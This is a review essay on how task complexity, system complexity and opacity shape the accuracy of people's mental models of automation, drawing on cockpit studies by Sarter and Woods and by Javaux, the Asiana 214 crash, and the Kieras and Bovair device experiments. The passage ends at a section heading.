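# How task complexity and system complexity affect the accuracy of people's mental models of automated systems

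## Mental models, task complexity and system complexity

People who supervise an automated system, or take advice from one, act on their beliefs about what it does, why it does it, and when it goes wrong. Psychologists call such a set of beliefs a mental model. Researchers have studied these models for decades in cockpits and control rooms, and more recently among users of artificial intelligence, because a person with a wrong model may trust the system when it is failing or resist it when it is working properly. They disagree about whether the models go wrong because the task is difficult, because the system is complex, or because so much of the system is hidden from view.

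Some automated systems require a much simpler mental model than others. In one laboratory task, a person at a simulated production line decides whether parts are defective, with advice from an AI inspector that errs on a particular kind of part. After getting feedback on enough parts, the person may notice the pattern and stop taking the advice on that kind, which requires a mental model of only one fact. An airliner's crew, by contrast, supervises an autopilot with many modes. Each mode has its own rules for interpreting inputs and acting, so the same turn of a knob can have different effects in different modes. Dozens of rules determine when the autopilot changes modes, and some take effect without any command from the pilots. When the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise.

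Complexity could explain a poorer mental model, but so could the crew's harder job in the meantime, its fewer chances to see each rule at work, or a display that leaves much out. Telling these explanations apart requires a separate term for each.

### What a mental model can be true to

*[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, describes a mental model as a person's internal representation of a system, built through use and shaped by prior knowledge and expectations. Mental models are usually divided into functional models, which are knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, and structural models, which are knowledge of how it works inside. For example, a driver with a functional model of cruise control knows that a button holds the current speed and that the brake releases it. The structural model that Hoffman, Mueller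 and colleagues (2018) use in *Metrics for Explainable AI* includes a magnet on the drive shaft, a control unit that works out the car's speed from the shaft's rotation, and an electric motor that moves the accelerator linkage.

Practitioners often say they want something between the two. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a qualitative study of AI for reading chest X-rays, radiologists and AI developers agreed that users need to know roughly how the system produces its output, what it was trained to detect and what its limits are. "You don't need to understand deep algorithms, just where the answers come from," said a radiologist with 24 years' experience. The radiologists also insisted on knowledge of radiology. That knowledge is a model of the domain rather than the machine, and a person with a good model of one may have a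 poor model of the other.

Fidelity is how closely a mental model matches the system in the respects that a researcher tests. Hoffman and colleagues list the questions that lead users to seek an explanation, including how the system works, what it will do next, and how to avoid its failures. A mental model can be accurate for one of these questions and inaccurate for another. For example, a driver who knows about the magnet on the drive shaft understands the mechanism but may not foresee that the car will gather speed on a steep descent. Another driver, who has been down that hill twice, can predict what the car will do there without ever having heard of the magnet.

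Knowing when a system fails matters most in practice. Researchers who study AI advice use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. A person can know which cases fall on each side without knowing why, as the worker on the simulated production line does. A small functional error can cause harm even when the rest of the mental model is sound. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI that reads and edits files on its own. The programmer wrongly believes that the agent cannot read files named in .gitignore, a list that tells version-control software which files to leave out. Sensitive data may go to an outside company as a result.

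### Task complexity

Task complexity means how demanding the decision itself is, based on how many cues it involves, how they interact and how they change over time. The standard starting point is *Task complexity* (Wood, 1986), which breaks every task into products (what the person has to bring about), the acts required to produce them, and the information cues those acts depend on. It derives three dimensions of complexity from these elements. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and the number of cues each act requires. Coordinative complexity concerns the relations among acts, such as the order in which they must be done. Dynamic complexity is how much the acts, the cues and the relations among them change during the task.

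A count in Wood's spirit is easy to do by hand. Suppose the worker on the production line performs two acts: examine the part (three cues: colour, shape, size) and respond to the AI's verdict (one cue, the verdict). Component complexity is the sum of cues over acts:

3 + 1 = 4

One act has to precede the other, so there is a single coordinative link, and since every part makes the same demands the dynamic term is zero. Now take a simplified descent under autopilot. The pilot sets the new altitude (two cues: the clearance and the present altitude), chooses a descent mode (three: distance to go, speed, current mode) and watches the aircraft level off (three: altitude, vertical speed, mode display). That makes

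2 + 3 + 3 = 8

with two links of precedence. If the controller then adds a speed limit halfway down, the pilot has a further act with, say, two cues of its own. The component count goes from 8 to 10 in mid-task, and that change is what the dynamic term registers. A real descent would score far higher. The numbers also depend on how finely the analyst slices the acts, so they serve for comparing tasks that the same analyst has sliced in the same way and for little else.

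Later frameworks went beyond counting acts. Campbell (1988) identified four sources of complexity: multiple possible paths to a goal, multiple outcomes to satisfy at once, conflict between those outcomes, and uncertainty about which paths lead to which outcomes. Liu and Li (2012) compiled ten dimensions: size, variety, ambiguity, relationships, variability, unreliability, novelty, incongruity, action complexity and time pressure. Some of these depend on more than the task itself; novelty, for example, depends on who is doing the task.

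Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, turned the frameworks of Wood, Campbell, and Liu and Li into scoring formulas and applied them to 4,238 decision scenarios written by language models. The Liu and Li scores correlated at 0.83 with the Wood scores and at 0.81 with the Campbell scores, while the Wood and Campbell scores correlated at 0.64. The composite score also correlated at 0.86 with the length of the text, even among scenarios of the same intended difficulty, so part of the agreement between the frameworks may only mean that longer scenarios contain more things to count.

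A deeper problem with counting is that a large total does not necessarily require people to process many cues in parallel, which is what burdens them, according to *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017). Beckmann and Goode compared how well 294 university students controlled four simulated systems that differed in their numbers of variables and relationships. Neither total proved a suitable indicator of complexity. The largest number of influences on any single output looked more promising. If an output depends on three variables at once, a person must keep all three in mind together, which is not necessary even for thirty variables that can be considered one at a time. By this reasoning, the dozens of transition rules in an autopilot matter less as a total than the few that apply at the same moment.

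Beckmann and Goode also distinguish complexity, which is a property of the task and the circumstances in which someone performs it, from difficulty, which is what a particular person experiences. Prior knowledge reduces difficulty because a practised operator recognises a single familiar pattern where a novice reads each cue separately. Studies that infer complexity from poor performance confuse the two, since by that measure a descent would count as simple whenever an experienced pilot flew it.

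### System complexity and opacity

System complexity is the number of states, rules and interactions that determine the automation's behaviour. It can stay fixed while task complexity changes. An autopilot has the same rules on a quiet night over the ocean as on a descent through storms into a crowded airport. Experimenters do not always separate the two kinds of complexity. In many laboratory studies, participants manage a simulated stock, such as an inventory, and researchers attribute participants' errors to the structure of the simulated system. *Task complexity in individual stock control tasks for laboratory experiments* argues that these tasks are more complex than the underlying system, and that the studies rarely account for the additional complexity.

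Opacity is the degree to which a system's states and rules are hidden from the user. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) uses the computer scientist Ed Felten's distinction between algorithms that are confidential and algorithms that experts understand well but that are too intricate for a layperson to follow. A lender that refuses every applicant below a certain income, but keeps this single rule secret, has an algorithm of the first kind. It could end the opacity by publishing one sentence. The chess engine Stockfish is an example of the second kind. Publishing its source code has done very little to help ordinary players predict its moves, because hardly anyone who reads the code could work out the engine's next move in a difficult position.

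The distinction is less clear for large neural networks. Anyone can download the billions of numbers that make up an open model's weights, but this does not show them the rules those numbers amount to. Such a system is opaque largely because it is complex, so disclosure alone does not help. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* similarly distinguishes algorithmic transparency, where a system's processes are visible, from cognitive transparency, where users experience its reasoning as understandable. However, users can find the reasoning understandable and still be wrong about it.

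### How researchers measure fidelity

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to elicit it indirectly, and each method captures a different part of it.

In a prediction test, participants see new cases and say what the system will do. The test is quick, has right answers, and comes closest to measuring what a supervisor needs. Its weakness is that the score depends on which cases are chosen. Suppose an AI inspector judges 90 parts in 100 correctly. A participant who always predicts a correct judgment scores 90 percent without learning anything about the errors. Hoffman and colleagues therefore want researchers to give a clear rationale for the cases and to have participants rate their confidence and explain each prediction in their own words.

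In teach-back, people explain the system as they would to a learner. The researcher breaks the explanation into propositions and compares them with an expert's. The expert account of cruise control quoted by Hoffman and colleagues contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, so a driver who produces three of the six propositions has half the model by that measure. This count misses false beliefs unless the researcher scores them too, and it favours articulate people. Explaining a system also teaches the explainer, so teach-back may improve the mental model it is meant to measure.

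Think-aloud studies, in which people talk while they work, give richer material and show the mental model in use. The recordings are slow to transcribe and code. If the researcher interrupts with questions, the results depend heavily on how skilfully the researcher asks them. People may also never put into words what they do by habit.

Questionnaires are the cheapest method, but their results are the easiest to misread. An item such as "I understand how this system works" records how well people feel they understand the system, and people tend to overestimate their understanding of complex systems. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses self-reported understanding and states that it did not measure mental models. *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions* points out that surveys after the event capture only a final state, as people remember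 it, and miss how the mental model changed along the way. It favours logs of what users did.

Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of a person's mental model. Reliance means acting on a system's output, with or without an accurate model of the system. Someone who follows every recommendation of a system that is nearly always right will do well without understanding it. For control tasks, Beckmann and Goode describe an "ad hoc" approach in which the person makes a change, repeats it if the outcome moves towards the target, and compensates if it moves away. This can produce acceptable results without any knowledge of the system's structure. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect.

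The same person can do well on one test of a mental model and poorly on another. In a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns, also cited by Hoffman and colleagues, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. Other studies have found that different methods can agree, so it is sensible, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend, to use more than one and check. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* used three measures. Test drivers, engineers and members of the public watched video replays of drives, and the study collected their predictions of what the car would have done in altered circumstances, their choices among ready-made explanations, and their free-text accounts. It treated agreement among these measures as a hypothesis to test.

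### Inconsistent measurement across the field

Studies do not usually take such care. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some evaluated what users understood of one specific system, while others elicited lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as "AI" or "voice assistants". Only beliefs about a specific system can be scored against a definite truth. The review also found that researchers look for more than functional and structural models. Some studies presuppose that people understand an AI by analogy with something familiar, or as a kind of person.

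They found that researchers chose their methods based less on a theory of what a mental model is than on the type of system and the habits of their own research community. The pattern was clearest for predictive and explainable AI and for self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. This matters most when comparing simple and complex systems, because if the type of system determines the test, a difference in fidelity may partly reflect the different tests. For example, a finding that people understand a classifier better than a driver-assistance system could arise because one team scored predictions and the other coded interviews.

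Sanchez, Yun and colleagues make the same complaint, warning that results are hard to compare because the methods rest on different assumptions. They sort the methods into conversation led by the researcher, conversation led by the participant, structured judgments such as prediction tests, and artefacts such as drawings. Sanchez is an author of both papers, so the second adds little independent support. Hoffman and colleagues provide more support with cases, collected eight years before the review, in which different methods gave conflicting results about the same people. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single study, where one team varies the task or the system and keeps the test the same.

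### Four combinations and three views

Task complexity and system complexity vary separately, so each can be low or high while the other stays put.

| | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple task** | Accepting or rejecting parts with advice from an inspector that errs on one kind of part | Checking whether a deep neural network has labelled a photograph of a cat correctly |
| **Complex task** | Choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, with help from a printed risk score that adds up five items | Flying a descent into a busy airport under an autopilot with many modes |

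Systems in any of the four cells can be more or less opaque. The inspector's one weakness may be shown on the screen or left for the worker to discover, and the autopilot may or may not display its mode changes.

Researchers who study operators' errors have drawn three different conclusions about their cause. One is that complexity itself distorts the mental model, because when a system has enough modes and interactions, people simplify it and leave out some things that will matter. Another is that a small model is enough if it fits the task, so a simplified state diagram of the machine, which formal analysts call the user model, can serve the operator well however complex the machine is. The third is that the cause is opacity, and that people could form accurate models even of intricate systems if designers let them see the system's current state and the rules it is following.

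## The view that complexity itself distorts operators' mental models

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the parts of some systems interact in ways that let small failures combine into sequences neither designers nor operators foresaw. He called this property interactive complexity. He thought extra alarms and backups do not reliably fix it, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest. He treated speed separately, calling a system tightly coupled when one event follows another so fast that people have little time to work out what is happening.

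A count of modes gives some idea of the scale. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who put the number of thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner at about 25. Twenty-five modes form

25 × 24 / 2 = 300

pairs. Most of those pairs probably have no bearing on each other, but a pilot cannot find out which ones do by studying the modes one at a time.

*Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft* (Javaux, Masson and De Keyser, 1994) sorts cockpit equipment by how it behaves once a pilot has activated it. The switch for the no-smoking sign has a single effect, which depends only on whether the sign is already lit. Lowering the landing gear sets off a fixed sequence, so the pilot has to know the steps. An autopilot's next action depends on conditions that change while it is running, so to predict it the pilot has to know the rules and keep track of the conditions.

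People who control a process by hand learn how it behaves by acting on it and watching the results. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes this practice away. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators therefore face the hardest situations with little recent practice. The Flight Safety Foundation reports a similar complaint from the audience at an industry presentation: airlines expect crews to deal with malfunctions by flying manually, but normally require them to keep the automation on from takeoff until a few minutes before landing.

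Perrow's argument implies that the operator of a complex system has many interactions to know about, and Bainbridge's implies that the operator gets little practice with most of them. If both are right, we would expect operators to have accurate beliefs about what they use every day and patchy or mistaken beliefs about much of the rest, even after years in the job.

### What experienced airline pilots did not know

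Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, studied this among airline pilots. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) collects three papers that journals published in 1992, 1994 and 1995. The papers concern the flight management system, the computers, displays and controls that pilots use to direct an airliner's automatic flight.

The first paper reports a questionnaire sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. Of those who replied, 67 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Only about 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those who had had problems with the automation may have been the most likely to do so, so the percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general.

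The accounts in the reports are more useful. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer manages climbs and descents along a calculated path. In one case, controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where its descent should have begun. Its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the crew worked out why and started down, and the computer then had the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded, and 54 concerned entries that the computer rejected, mostly because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. Those 54 are better evidence of inconsistent software than of complexity.

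Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft over 15 simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered the standard procedures, which the course taught as "recipes" (Sarter and Woods's term). In the later sessions, the pilots' mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, does during a normal takeoff, but had trouble using that knowledge when the takeoff went wrong.

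For the second paper, 20 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on the line and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around events that would reveal what each pilot believed about the automation. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 did badly on each of seven other tasks.

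One of the seven tasks was to stop a takeoff at 40 knots. Above 64 knots the autothrottle no longer drives the thrust levers, so the pilot can simply pull them back. Below 64 knots it still drives them towards takeoff power, so they will move forward again when released unless the pilot first disconnects the autothrottle. The pilots were in a stationary aircraft and had time to think. Asked what they would do, 16 of the 20 described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. The other four disconnected it at once, but one of them thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for, so only three of the 20 gave the right answer for the right reason.

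Another task came late in the approach, after the autopilot had locked on to the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. The pilots had to say how they would leave approach mode if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, and seven knew none. Another seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that does not. A pilot avoiding a collision may not have time to try a second method.

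Experience made a large difference on only three tasks:

| Task | New pilots in difficulty (of 6) | Experienced pilots in difficulty (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the navigation computer to fly outbound along a line from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Saying what happens if the aircraft climbs too steeply in vertical-speed mode | 6 | 5 |
| Programming a short descent during cruise to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |

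None of the experienced pilots had trouble with a descent to avoid traffic, which comes up in ordinary flying, but Sarter and Woods report no major advantage for experience when pilots had to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, which is rare. The complexity view predicts this pattern, although with groups of six and 14 the study could have missed moderate differences.

The pilots were not always aware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. In the survey, 54 percent of pilots new to computerised cockpits admitted not understanding some modes and features, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had flown such an aircraft before. Some of that difference must be real learning. But the simulator sessions revealed more problems, and more serious ones, than the survey answers had suggested, especially among experienced pilots, and Sarter and Woods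 suspected overconfidence. Pilots who rely on a few familiar methods rarely find out what the other methods do.

The third paper is about automation that changes mode by itself, and it uses the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. A pilot could put that aircraft into a mode called open descent in three ways. Two involved pulling a knob. The third was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and the autopilot had begun levelling off. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising the aircraft was within that range. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot held the selected speed by descending steeply. Ten seconds before impact, the crew understood what had happened.

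Pilots also miss mode changes that the cockpit displays normally. Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused uncommanded changes of vertical mode. The display showed each change as usual, but 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. Boeing researchers found that pilots failed to notice 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one.

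These studies show that experienced professionals can hold inaccurate models of a complex system. They are weaker evidence that complexity causes the inaccuracy, because none compared the autopilot with a simpler one. Sarter and Woods blamed poor displays as well as gaps in knowledge, and thought each made the other worse, since a pilot who cannot see what the automation is doing cannot learn from it. Woods and Sarter (1998) later concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command while the crew's mental model has a gap and the feedback is weak.

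### Forty-four rules for four modes

People often call cockpit automation too complex without defining complexity. Denis Javaux, of the University of Liège, wanted a definition precise enough to predict where pilots' knowledge would fail. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results* (1998), he examined four vertical modes of the autopilot on Boeing 737 models with electronic displays, the same family as Sarter and Woods's aircraft. Altitude hold keeps the aircraft level, and altitude acquisition levels it off as it nears a selected height. Level change takes it up or down to a new height, and vertical speed holds a chosen rate of climb or descent.

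Javaux listed all 44 rules by which these four modes arm, engage or disengage. He estimated that the whole autopilot had more than one hundred rules and perhaps more than two hundred. The airline's operations manual scattered the rules for a single mode over several sections, omitted some and misstated others, so a pilot who had memorized it would still have had an inaccurate model of the autopilot. To complete the list, Javaux needed the maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and several simulator sessions.

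Javaux then tried to measure how hard each rule is to apply. One rule engages vertical-speed mode when three conditions are all true: the autopilot is in altitude acquisition, the pilot selects a new altitude, and the new altitude differs from the old one by more than 100 feet. A pilot working out whether the mode will engage can therefore stop at the first false condition. Javaux's measure, which he called syntactical complexity, is the average number of conditions the pilot has to check before knowing the answer.

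For this rule he gives 1.75. The figure follows if each condition is equally likely to be true or false. The pilot always checks the first condition. The second check is necessary only if the first condition is true, which happens half the time, and the third only if the first two are both true, which happens a quarter of the time:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75

A fourth condition would add 1/8 and a fifth 1/16. For *n* conditions joined by AND, the expected number of checks is

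1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

which never reaches 2. A rule with ten conditions scores 1.998, hardly more than a rule with three, although it is surely much harder to learn.

Rules that mix AND with OR can score higher. Suppose a mode engages if A and B are both true, or if C and D are both true. Checking the first pair takes 1.5 steps on average. That pair fails three times in four, and the pilot then spends another 1.5 steps on the second pair, so the overall average is 1.5 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.625 steps. Three of Javaux's 44 rules stood out in this way, those for engaging altitude hold, level change and vertical speed on command. All three become complicated once the aircraft is in approach mode, which is also where Sarter and Woods's pilots had struggled.

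Javaux nevertheless judged the measure a failure for his main purpose. It counts the work of applying a rule the pilot already knows, but many of the errors came from pilots who did not know the rule or had it wrong. It also scores each rule in isolation, so it cannot show when a rule is easy to confuse with a similar one.

Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, had more success with a different count. They asked airline pilots which mode changes they found complex and scored those changes by cyclomatic complexity, a software engineering measure that counts the independent paths through a program. The changes that pilots named had high scores. A mode change with one condition scores 2 and a change with two conditions joined by AND scores 3, so the score keeps rising with each added condition, whereas Javaux's levels off. This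 may partly explain the better result. The two studies also set out to predict different things, since Vakil and Hansman used pilots' reports of what they found complex, which leave out any mode changes the pilots didn't know about.

### How pilots simplify the rules

Equal odds suit a coin better than a cockpit. If each of three conditions holds 99 times in 100, the expected number of checks is

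1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

A conscientious pilot would make nearly three checks every time and almost always find everything in order. Javaux's more promising explanation starts from how memory handles conditions that are almost always met.

He called the first mechanism frequential simplification. Pilots remember a rule well if the autopilot applies it often, but they tend to forget any condition in the rule that is nearly always true. For example, pressing the altitude-hold switch levels the aircraft off at its present height, unless the autopilot has locked on to the glide slope, the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times in a normal flight, but hardly ever on the glide slope, so they forget the condition and remember only that pressing the switch engages altitude hold.

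The shorter rule works until a controller asks for a level-off during the final approach. Javaux describes pilots pressing the switch repeatedly with no effect. To leave approach mode, they have to press a go-around switch, retune the radio receiver, or disconnect the autopilot and turn off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot how to steer. A pilot who remembers the missing condition must still recall a second procedure, under time pressure and close to the ground.

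Forgetting the condition has little effect on most days. If the condition isn't met once in 200 uses, a pilot who has forgotten it still predicts the autopilot's behavior correctly the other 199 times, and each correct prediction strengthens the pilot's belief in the wrong rule.

Pilots may not know a rule at all if it rarely applies. For example, if an aircraft in vertical-speed mode cannot maintain its airspeed and slows to 5 knots below the selected speed, the autopilot switches to level change to protect the aircraft from a stall. This seldom happens in service, and Javaux found that some pilots did not know about it.

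The second mechanism, inferential simplification, comes from people's habit of looking for regularities. The habit often gives an accurate result. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough on the control column will disengage any of the four modes, so one general rule can replace four separate ones. But the habit leads to errors when a pattern has an exception. After a climb in level change or vertical speed, or after takeoff, the autopilot levels off as it approaches the selected altitude. Pilots extend this pattern to the go-around, the climb that follows an abandoned landing. With both autopilots engaged, however, the aircraft levels off after a go-around only if two extra conditions are also met. The target altitude must have been more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and the tailplane trim must be suitable for flight on one autopilot.

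At most airports both conditions are true, so the first mechanism also makes the pilot forget them, and both mechanisms lead him to the same wrong rule. If either condition is false, the aircraft climbs past the altitude at which he expects it to stop. A steady red light warns of the trim condition, but it is at the edge of the pilot's field of view, and during a go-around he looks almost entirely at one display in front of him.

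Neither mechanism depends on the number of rules alone. A pilot might remember two hundred perfectly regular rules as a few general ones that are all correct, yet could still make a mistake with ten rules if one has a rare exception. Having more rules gives people a reason to look for shortcuts, but rarity and irregularity determine which shortcuts go wrong. This claim is narrower than "complexity distorts mental models", and more useful because investigators can start with the rare and irregular cases.

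Javaux acknowledged that the evidence for his analysis was preliminary. He reported that it explained most if not all of the difficulties that instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena had described or that were already in the literature, but he had developed the mechanisms with those difficulties in mind. Stronger evidence came from several errors that he predicted before anyone had reported them, and that the instructors then confirmed. He does not say how many of his predictions failed. His estimates of how often each rule and condition came up were also supplied by the instructors, some of whom rarely flew in normal service. He planned to test the predictions properly with simulator experiments and questionnaires for pilots.

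Vakil and Hansman's survey, two years later, provides evidence on whether complicated mode changes trouble pilots, but not on whether pilots forget the conditions that Javaux's theory predicts they will. Testing that would take an experiment that varied how often pilots met a condition while keeping the number of rules the same.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The weather was clear and the crew was making a visual approach. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected the 777's level-change mode to descend faster. The altitude selected on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation started a climb instead. The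 pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

Pulling the levers back in that mode put the autothrottle into a state called hold, in which it does not control speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The 777's autothrottle does this in most circumstances, even when the crew has switched it off but left it armed, though not in hold. None of the pilots noticed the falling speed in time, and it dropped from a target of 137 knots to about 103.

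The pilot's belief looks very much like one of Javaux's simplified rules, because the protection nearly always works and a pilot might fly for years without encountering the exception. This pilot was also still completing his training on the 777, so he had had little chance to encounter it.

The Board gave the probable cause as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and a delay in abandoning the landing. As a contributing factor, it cited the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately, and said that these made a mode error more likely. It also listed poor communication between the pilots, too little training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor pilot, and fatigue.

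A pilot who understood the autothrottle would probably have pushed the levers forward, as would one who misunderstood it but looked at the airspeed. The accident therefore supports a modest version of the complexity view, in which a rare exception produced a false belief that led to harm because of other failures.

### The objection that better training would fix it

One objection is that airlines could use simulators to teach pilots the rules they seldom encounter. Official reviews give this objection some support. A 1996 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it worked. According to the journalist David Learmount, the report also severely criticised their training. The Asiana investigators found fault with training too, and Sarter and Woods's results show that pilots learn what they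 practise.

The first difficulty in training pilots is lack of time. Practising 150 rules for five minutes each would take 12.5 hours in a simulator, and the pilot would meet each rule in only one situation. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had too little time to teach the systems. They taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service, where some rules seldom come up. One piece of advice was that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". Woods and Sarter add that when airlines find a better way to train, competition pushes them to shorten the course rather than produce more proficient pilots.

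Airlines could teach the few exceptions that are both dangerous and easy to forget, rather than every rule, and Javaux's analysis is a reasonable way to find them. But someone has to know the exceptions first, and in his case the operations manual did not contain them all. Pilots would also need repeated practice because, on his account, their memory of a rule weakens when they do not use it.

Pilots can know a rule and still fail to apply it. After the simulated flight to San Francisco, 15 percent of the pilots correctly described what the autothrottle does during takeoff, but they had not used that knowledge when asked to stop at 40 knots. Sarter and Woods therefore recommended practice in realistic situations throughout a pilot's career rather than more facts in the classroom. They saw training as part of the remedy and also wanted designers to reduce the number and complexity of modes.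 Learmount reports that the 1996 review likewise called for "system solutions, not just point solutions".

Boeing researchers have tried to address the problem through design. Rosenkrans describes their new autopilot interface, which was built from scratch and uses seven modes to cover everything from taxiing to landing. Its labels name what the aircraft will do, such as "climb" or "left turn", so pilots no longer have to memorise a set of rules for each mode. Rosenkrans gives no error rates for crews using it. Even a large improvement would be hard to interpret, because the design both simplifies the rules and makes them easier to see.

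Pilots simplify the system for themselves. Sarter and Woods found that they become proficient in a few modes and keep to them, and that experienced pilots choose with some care. When asked to fly outbound from a radio beacon at low altitude, 93 percent of the experienced pilots used a simple mode on the main panel, while 83 percent of the new pilots used the navigation computer, which takes longer and keeps the pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. Keeping to a few modes reduces what a pilot has to understand on an ordinary day, but it doesn't help when the autopilot changes modes without a command, as it does when the aircraft gets too slow in vertical speed mode.

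## The view that a small model fitted to the task is enough

Pilots who keep to a few familiar modes rely on a small mental model, and people do the same with machines much more complicated than an autopilot. Few people know how the telephone network connects a call, but almost anyone can dial a number on another continent. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used this example to ask what operators gain from knowing how a machine works. One answer is that operators need only the distinctions their task requires and can safely ignore the rest.

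### What people gained from a diagram

David Kieras and Susan Bovair asked people to make one of four indicator lights flash on a control panel that also had a power switch, a three-position selector and two push buttons. A rote group of 20 people learned ten procedures for doing this, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. A model group of another 20 learned the same procedures in the same way, but first studied a diagram of what the panel supposedly controlled.

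In the diagram, the device was a phaser bank, a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster, then to a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector determined which accumulator could fire the phasers. The model group had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on how the device worked before starting the procedures.

The model group spent 1,141 seconds learning the diagram. They then learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group, which saved them about 760 seconds over ten procedures. They therefore finished training more than six minutes after the rote group.

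The model group remembered the procedures better than the rote group and could improvise. Over three tests, two on the same day and one about a week later, the model group followed a correct procedure 80 percent of the time and the rote group 67 percent. By the last test, the gap had narrowed to 78 percent versus 71 percent. Kieras and Bovair had also put unnecessary steps into some of the procedures. After a week, the model group took a shortcut in 48 percent of the trials that allowed one, and the rote group in 16 percent.

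About four-fifths of the saving in training time came from three procedures. One was the first that people learned, and the other two introduced switching to the second accumulator when the first had failed. That step is easy to work out from the diagram but looks arbitrary without it.

In a second experiment, ten new people had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. Firing from the main accumulator takes at least seven actions, and the five people who had studied the diagram averaged 7.4 on their first attempt. Four of the other five first found the sequence for the secondary accumulator, which needs only five actions, and they took an average of 26 actions to find it. One person without the diagram complained, "You guys are changing the rules." The difference disappeared with practice, and both groups needed about eight actions by their last run through the malfunctions.

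The diagram came with a story, some invented physics and a list of connections, any of which might have helped. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, tested the connections separately from the story and physics. Some people learned the connections without the story, and the parts had plain names such as "buffer" and "pulser". Others read about dilithium crystals and the physics of phasers, but not about which control affected what. People who knew the connections tried 6.3 actions on average before getting the right result, with or without the story. Those who did not know them tried 17.7 with the story and physics and 24.3 with neither. The difference between these two groups could have been chance, since each had only five people.

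A structural model therefore helped even though it had very little detail. Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of a mechanism is useful when it lets people work out what to do, and that it can be superficial and incomplete. Such knowledge may not be useful if the device is very simple or its operator has practised the procedures well.

A small model can also mislead people. The model group made fewer errors than the rote group (174 versus 300), but in about 49 of those errors, people didn't press a firing button when they should have, compared with about 15 in the rote group. The model group's members had looked at the lights and wrongly concluded that there was no point in pressing the button.

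### Mental models as many-to-one maps

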